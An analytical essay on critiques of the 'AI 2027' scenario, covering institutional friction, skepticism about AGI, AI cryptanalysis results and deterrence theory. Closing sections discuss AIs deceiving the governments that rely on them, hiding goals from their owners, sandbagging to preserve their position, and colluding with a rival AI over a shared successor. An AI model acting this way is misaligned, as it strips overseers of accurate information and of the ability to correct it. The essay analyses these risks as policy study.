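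Regulators can act sooner if they already have the power. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported that later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

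Allison's account of organizations would explain this as a consumer agency investigating AI companies as it would other businesses. That is a simpler explanation than another punishment for Anthropic, since OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon, also received a subpoena. The scenario has no such agency. Its subpoenas come from Congress after a leak, whereas the commission began investigating in the summer without waiting for new legislation. An agency that already had OpenBrain's records of safety incidents might learn about Agent-4 before the *New York Times* did.

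### Would an emergency unite them?

A defender of the scenario could reply that all this happened in relatively calm conditions. In *AI 2027*, the mood among officials who know about the AI is as grim by August 2027 as in the worst part of the Cold War. People who feared losing everything to China might stop arguing over contract terms.

Conditions in 2026 weren't entirely calm, because the United States was fighting Iran, though few Americans thought that Iran could conquer them. During that campaign, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By Lacey's account, Claude was helping American forces choose targets at the time. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost so that troops wouldn't lose them in the middle of the fighting. The war made the company more accommodating, but both sides continued the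 dispute.

The Korean War is a better test, because American soldiers were fighting Chinese troops and the government feared a wider war with the Soviet Union. In April 1952 a strike threatened to stop steel production. Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a strike would leave soldiers short of weapons. The companies sued at once. On June 2, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to take the mills. He returned them the same day, and the steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

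Truman's government, the steel companies, the union and the Court all knew there was a war but still disagreed about who should give way. The case also bears directly on the scenario's plan for datacenters. In 1952 the Defense Production Act still allowed the President to requisition property, but Truman hadn't used its procedures, which his lawyers considered too slow. A president in a hurry might make the same mistake.

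*AI 2027* is right to have Congress turn on the White House after the public learns from a newspaper that an American company has been hiding a dangerous AI with the government's knowledge. Other emergencies have brought the government together, at least for a time. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized the use of force with only one vote against, and the Supreme Court didn't seriously limit the detention of suspected terrorists until June 2004. But Americans had all seen those attacks and almost nobody blamed the President for them, whereas the news in *AI 2027* is closer to a scandal.

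Whether such conflict would change the ending depends on how quickly each institution can act. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, but the appeals court took more than six months to decide its case. If the White House ordered a seizure of datacenters in August 2027, a judge could freeze the order by September and keep the chips where they were, but a final ruling would probably come after superintelligence arrived. A lawsuit over Agent-4 would help much less, since OpenBrain could make more than two years of ordinary algorithmic progress in the 17 days before the first order.

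## Do the critics underestimate what AI can do?

Courts, allies and legislatures might restrain an AI race if AI took years to become dangerous. Some critics doubt that AI will ever do certain things the scenarios describe, such as breaking into a well-protected nuclear network or replacing a commander's judgment. Jon Lindsay, the most skeptical, puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero".

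### Lindsay's case against AGI

Lindsay thinks talk of AGI resembles religious prophecy, with paradise for believers and an apocalypse for everyone else. He also finds it full of contradictions, and takes his examples from a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. They expect AI to shape world order and also to destabilize everything. They write that leaders won't be able to trust their best intelligence, but also that machines will kill with little uncertainty.

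In logic, a contradiction lets someone prove anything. If "AI will bring order" is both true and false, then "AI will bring order or the moon is cheese" is true because its first half is true. But the first half is also false, so the second half must be true, and the moon is cheese.

Kissinger and his co-authors may not have contradicted themselves, though. AI could strengthen one country and destabilize another, and a drone can hit a house precisely even if whoever sent it is wrong about who lives there. The complaint fits *AI 2027* even less well. *AI 2027* tells one story up to a committee vote and then offers two alternative endings, so it could be wrong about every event without contradicting itself.

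Lindsay has a stronger point about money. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American datacenters will reach $3 trillion by 2029. AI companies use dramatic promises to attract investors, as Mueller noted, and they also call for safety rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Defense contractors can sell weapons by warning that China will get superintelligence first. These incentives are a good reason to check such forecasts carefully, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong. They also don't explain Kokotajlo's behavior well. When he left OpenAI, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

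Lindsay's near-zero estimate depends partly on a demanding definition, a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area. The plot of *AI 2027* initially needs only an AI that is very good at AI research. Lindsay also relies on a 1979 remark by the philosopher John Haugeland that computers "don't give a damn". He thinks human intelligence can't be separated from people's commitments and what they have to lose. But a machine can be dangerous without caring about anything. Lindsay admits that a short essay can't do justice to these questions.

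Several of his warnings would still matter if he were wrong about AGI. Officers may trust automation too much and forget how to work without it. Leaders may start long wars because they expect AI to win them quickly. A sudden collapse in AI investment could cause a financial crisis. However, his claim that he worries far more about the ordinary politics of 2027 than about AGI depends on his estimate.

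### Fearon's game of Calvinball

Fearon doesn't rule out AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he objects to how people argue about it, comparing this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go.

Fearon illustrates this with an imaginary exchange. Someone suggests that AGI could take over a country's nuclear command network, and Fearon answers that the country should disconnect the network from all others. The other speaker then suggests that AGI could brainwash the people who run it, and Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that. If AGI built a perfect missile defense, he says, the other country could smuggle bombs in. When the speaker suggests that AGI could detect all smuggling, Fearon replies, "That would really be something."

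Fearon thinks people can't have a useful discussion of policy if they are free to assume that AGI will have any power physics allows. Under that assumption, the only rational course would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

But some people hold roughly these views. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban that governments would enforce with airstrikes if necessary, and Kokotajlo's team opposes racing. Fearon has shown that assuming unlimited powers leads to extreme policies, but not that it makes policy impossible to discuss.

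Critics who rule out unfamiliar capabilities are also making an assumption. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the United States used atomic bombs 12 years later. But experts can also expect too much, as the US Air Force did in 1996 when it predicted that it would be able to find anything that moved.

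### Which limits are firm?

Fearon tries to make the discussion manageable by asking what even a superintelligence couldn't do. His limits vary in strength:

| Limit | What it rests on | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing travels faster than light | Well-tested physics | Very firm |
| No method of combining people's preferences meets a short list of reasonable conditions | A mathematical proof (Arrow's theorem) | Certain, but narrow |
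| AI can't foresee a general's private coin toss | Missing information | Firm until the information leaks |
| Combining reports from many sensors can take too much computing | An unproven conjecture about the hardest cases | Uncertain |
| New weapons take years to build and adopt | Experience with human organizations | Uncertain |

Arrow's theorem is proven, but it wouldn't constrain a dictator whose AI served only him, since he wouldn't need to combine different people's preferences.

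In 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the work needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Geist's argument for a limit on sensors needs only a weaker conjecture, which could still be true, and large problems remain infeasible even if the work grows slightly more slowly than an exponential. But the refutation shows that a limit most experts believe in can turn out not to exist.

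*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory sets no practical limit on AI because the theory's results are mainly about solving every case of a problem as the problem gets larger. This claim is too strong when an enemy is choosing the hardest cases.

Chaos is a better-established obstacle to prediction. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Single neurons can also behave chaotically, and *Superintelligence is not omniscience* explores whether chaos in the brain makes people hard to predict.

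But an AI may not need long forecasts. A pilot can't predict every gust of wind but still lands the plane by correcting its course. An AI that advises a president every day can watch how he reacts and try something else the next day.

### What happened to encryption in 2026

Fearon's argument that nuclear orders can be protected relies partly on encryption and partly on printed tables of random codes. Evidence of AI's ability in cryptography came in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos worked on it for about 60 hours with one human researcher.

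For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). Mythos recovered working keys for two test cases in a few hours on a single server. For the next size up, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which would still take about 10 million years on a computer that performed a billion billion operations a second.

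Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* also describes an improved attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack works on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling, while the real cipher has at least 10. It requires the victim to encrypt about 4 × 10³¹ pieces of text chosen by the attacker. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) emphasizes that neither result affected any system in use. It also reports that a separate team attacked HAWK by a different route using another company's model, GPT-5.6, so Anthropic's lead was small.

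On November 30 Anthropic published a more surprising result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards. Its AI had found a quantum algorithm that needs far less additional computation than experts expected as one part of the problem gets larger. This may not threaten the standards, because an attack of this kind can still require an enormous amount of computation even when the problem is small.

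As an illustration, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2 to the power of 20 × (log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 256, the new attack is useless because it takes 2¹²⁸⁰ steps, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for the old one. At *n* = 4,096, the new attack is far better, taking 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The main American standards keep the relevant *n* at 256 and gain strength in another way.

In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers reached a similar conclusion about the real attack. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards this way. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthened the case for using lattices with less structure. But the panel expects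 the attack to improve soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography.

The American standards agency NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its new standards. It also told organizations to adopt them faster and called for an urgent review of older projections, because AI was improving so quickly.

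American security agencies had issued a less reassuring statement the day before. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told the agencies about discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't say which systems they meant. The NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to switch to the new standards faster, and warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. That matters more for secrets that stay useful longer. The position of a missile truck is useless after a few days, but a recording of how a submarine sounds could be useful for decades.

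The published attacks show that AI can find weaknesses that experts missed, though not that it can read nuclear orders. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a cipher is safe just because people have failed to break it. Fearon's printed codes avoid this problem if the codes are random and nobody uses them twice. During the Second World War the Soviet Union printed some pages of its one-time codes twice, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of thousands of secret messages.

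### Isolated networks

Fearon's other main protection is to cut nuclear networks off from outside ones. He knows this can fail, since he mentions Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so people carried the worm in on removable drives. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010. In 2008, an infected drive let another worm into classified American military networks, and the Pentagon took more than a year to remove it.

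Isolating a network reduces the number of ways in but doesn't eliminate them, because people still have to update software and repair equipment. Suppose workers bring 100 drives or devices into an isolated network each week, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying undetected hostile software. The chance that at least one infected item gets in over a year is about 41 percent.

AI could raise those odds by making attacks easier. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* argues that Mythos matters because finding and exploiting flaws now takes less time, money and scarce expertise. It cites several serious flaws that Anthropic's models found in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developers then fixed.

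Nuclear command systems would be harder targets than Firefox. Anyone can read Firefox's code, but an attacker would first have to steal a nuclear command system's code or learn how the system worked. A program inside an isolated network also can't easily get new instructions. A very capable AI could cope with surprises on its own, but the stolen model in *AI 2027* takes up about 3 terabytes and needs many chips, so it wouldn't run unnoticed on an old military computer. The attacker would have to send in a much smaller program and prepare it for whatever it might find.

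Stuxnet is also a poor model for a disarming strike. Iran kept most of its centrifuges running and replaced the broken ones, while an attacker who disabled only some of a country's missiles could expect that country to fire the rest back.

### A rule for unfamiliar powers

Cryptographers have long had to plan for attacks that nobody has invented yet. They expect attacks to improve, but they don't assume that an attacker can do anything. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level a system can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly.

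Governments could assess other claimed AI capabilities in a similar way, by asking what information, access, equipment and time each would require, and which of the necessary steps anyone has demonstrated. More expensive or dangerous responses should require stronger evidence.

AI can already find software flaws, so governments should strengthen nuclear command networks now. Finding every submarine would require sensors that nobody has built, so governments can watch for signs that someone is building them. Nobody has shown that AI can control a chosen person's mind, so that possibility is a bad reason to bomb a rival's datacenters. Governments should still require two people to confirm a launch order, because this also protects against bribery and ordinary mistakes.

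This rule is weaker if AI improves as quickly as in *AI 2027*, because a government may then have only weeks between the first demonstration of a new capability and its use. It would have to take the cheap precautions years earlier, on weak evidence.

Researchers at RAND, including Geist, have also tried to turn the dispute into work on concrete strategies. One such strategy, in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), is a security system stable enough for rivals to adapt to advanced AI.

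### Does judgment stay with people?

Lindsay's best argument doesn't depend on his estimate of what AGI could do. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) treat AI as a way to produce predictions easily. As predictions become easier to produce, the good data and clear judgment people need to use them well become more valuable. An army at war often lacks the plentiful data and simple goal that an online shop has, so Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying more on AI would make people more important.

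They use "judgment" to mean deciding what to do in light of goals and values. Suppose a president decides to strike first only if there is at least a 20 percent chance that the enemy is about to attack. That threshold is a human judgment because it weighs the harm of starting a war against the harm of being struck first. The AI estimates the chance of an attack. If the true chance is 5 percent and the AI reports 30 percent, the president starts a war because of the AI's error, even though the AI had no part in setting the threshold.

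Agent-5 does something similar in the race ending of *AI 2027* when it warns American commanders of a Chinese first strike. The commanders still want to protect their country, but they rely on Agent-5 to tell them what threatens it. Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that commanders need human judgment more than ever, but it won't help much if all their information comes from one source.

People can also hand over judgment to machines that are bad at it. A tired officer who approves every target the AI suggests still has authority but isn't using it. Lindsay would probably agree, since he warns about overconfidence in automation.

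### Zweibelson's war without battles

Lindsay uses "eschatology", the study of the end of the world, as an insult. Less than three months after Lindsay's essay, Ben Zweibelson proposed "techno-eschatology" as a serious philosophy of war. Zweibelson directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, but his article, published by Marine Corps University Press, represents only his own views.

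His best point is that AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could adopt goals its owners didn't want and hide the change from them. Strategies that treat AGI as a very powerful weapon therefore leave out one of its main dangers.

Zweibelson also expects "phantasmal war", in which AGI destroys people's shared sense of reality instead of their armies. In one of his stories, 80 percent of Taiwan's people suddenly stop wanting to resist China, apparently because of something on their devices. He thinks the losers of such a war might not know it had happened. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could quickly make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful.

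Fearon's argument is stronger than Zweibelson's. Zweibelson doesn't explain how AGI would change so many minds at once. A war that nobody can detect is also hard to prepare for, and no evidence could show that it wasn't already happening.

Zweibelson also overstates the failure of existing ideas. Rulers have worried for centuries about armed servants who might turn on them, and Machiavelli advised princes not to rely on mercenaries for that reason. Zweibelson's own recommendations are mostly familiar ones, including export controls, sanctions, secrecy and perhaps a nonproliferation agreement. He could reply that these are for the years before AGI, when ordinary methods still work, but then conventional strategy remains useful for the whole period in which people can still choose what to do.

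### What deterrence leaves out

Several critics set aside the possibility that AI will act on its own goals. It is the only one of Mitre's five problems on which Fearon says he has no considered views. In the same collection, Mueller mentions in a footnote that AI might take over weapons and start wars by itself, but thinks this unlikely and avoidable in the near term and leaves it out of his analysis.

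The critics had good reasons to limit their subject, and Fearon doesn't dismiss AI's dangers in general. He worries most that AI will help individuals and small groups build biological weapons. He writes that if everyone could make a deadly, infectious germ, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI releases this type of weapon.

The omission still matters because the critics can't refute that ending by showing how governments deter each other. To deter an opponent, a government has to know who the opponent is, threaten something it values, and convince it that the punishment will follow. Leaders who wrongly trust an AI adviser don't meet the first condition, because they don't know they have an opponent.

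The Germans had this problem with Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who pretended to spy for them in Britain while working for the British. They had many ways to punish a traitor, but they didn't know he was deceiving them. In June 1944 he told them that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main invasion would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

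In the race ending, both governments trust AIs that are deceiving them. Each could threaten to shut its AI down for lying, but the threat works only if the AI expects to get caught, and a poor test might teach it to lie more carefully. Leaders would need independent sources of information and reliable ways to examine an AI's goals, a task closer to catching spies than to deterrence.

Strategic theory applies better to how the AIs would deal with each other. *AI 2027 response* doubts that Agent-4 would build a more capable successor without strong guarantees that it would share Agent-4's goals. Agent-4 might deliberately do the work badly to keep its position. The response also finds the bargain between the American and Chinese AIs implausible, because one is much stronger than the other.

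Fearon's work on why wars happen gives a reason to share that doubt. The stronger AI could promise to share power, then break that promise once it no longer needed a partner. *AI 2027* answers this by having the two AIs design Consensus-1 together, so they can build the terms of their bargain into it. But the weaker AI would still have to make sure the stronger one hadn't hidden something in the design.
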